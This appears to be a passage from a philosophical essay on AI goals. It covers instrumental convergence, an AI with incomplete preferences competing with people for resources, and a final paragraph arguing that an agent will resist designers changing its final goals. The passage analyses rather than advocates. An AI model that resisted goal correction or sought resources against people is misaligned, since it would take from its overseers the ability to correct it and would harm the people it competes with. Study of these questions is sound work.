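Agents with unpredictable final goals may still behave predictably. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. For example, we may not know whether Grace's creature will value a red ball at 11 or 14 blue ones, but every completion of its preferences favours having more balls of both colours. An AI system's preferences could likewise have many possible completions, all of which give it a reason to compete with people for resources.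 Bales thinks this is especially concerning if the system's goals extend over long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy, for example if it values every chess win, anywhere and at any time, without limit.

None of this makes bad goals inevitable. Bostrom says we can predict a system's goals partly from what its designers want, if they are competent enough to give it those goals. A system copied from a human brain might instead inherit that person's motives. Developers already have some influence over a system's goals. For example, fine-tuning moved a small language model's choices towards the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly.

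The best time to use that influence may be before the gaps close. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent will usually try to stop others from changing its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An agent that has settled on valuing one forest at ten symphonies would therefore have a reason to resist designers who wanted to change that to five. If it still had a gap between five and ten, it would have no such reason, since either figure would preserve all its strict preferences. It might still object if it wanted to settle the matter itself, or if it suspected that the designers would change more than the gap.
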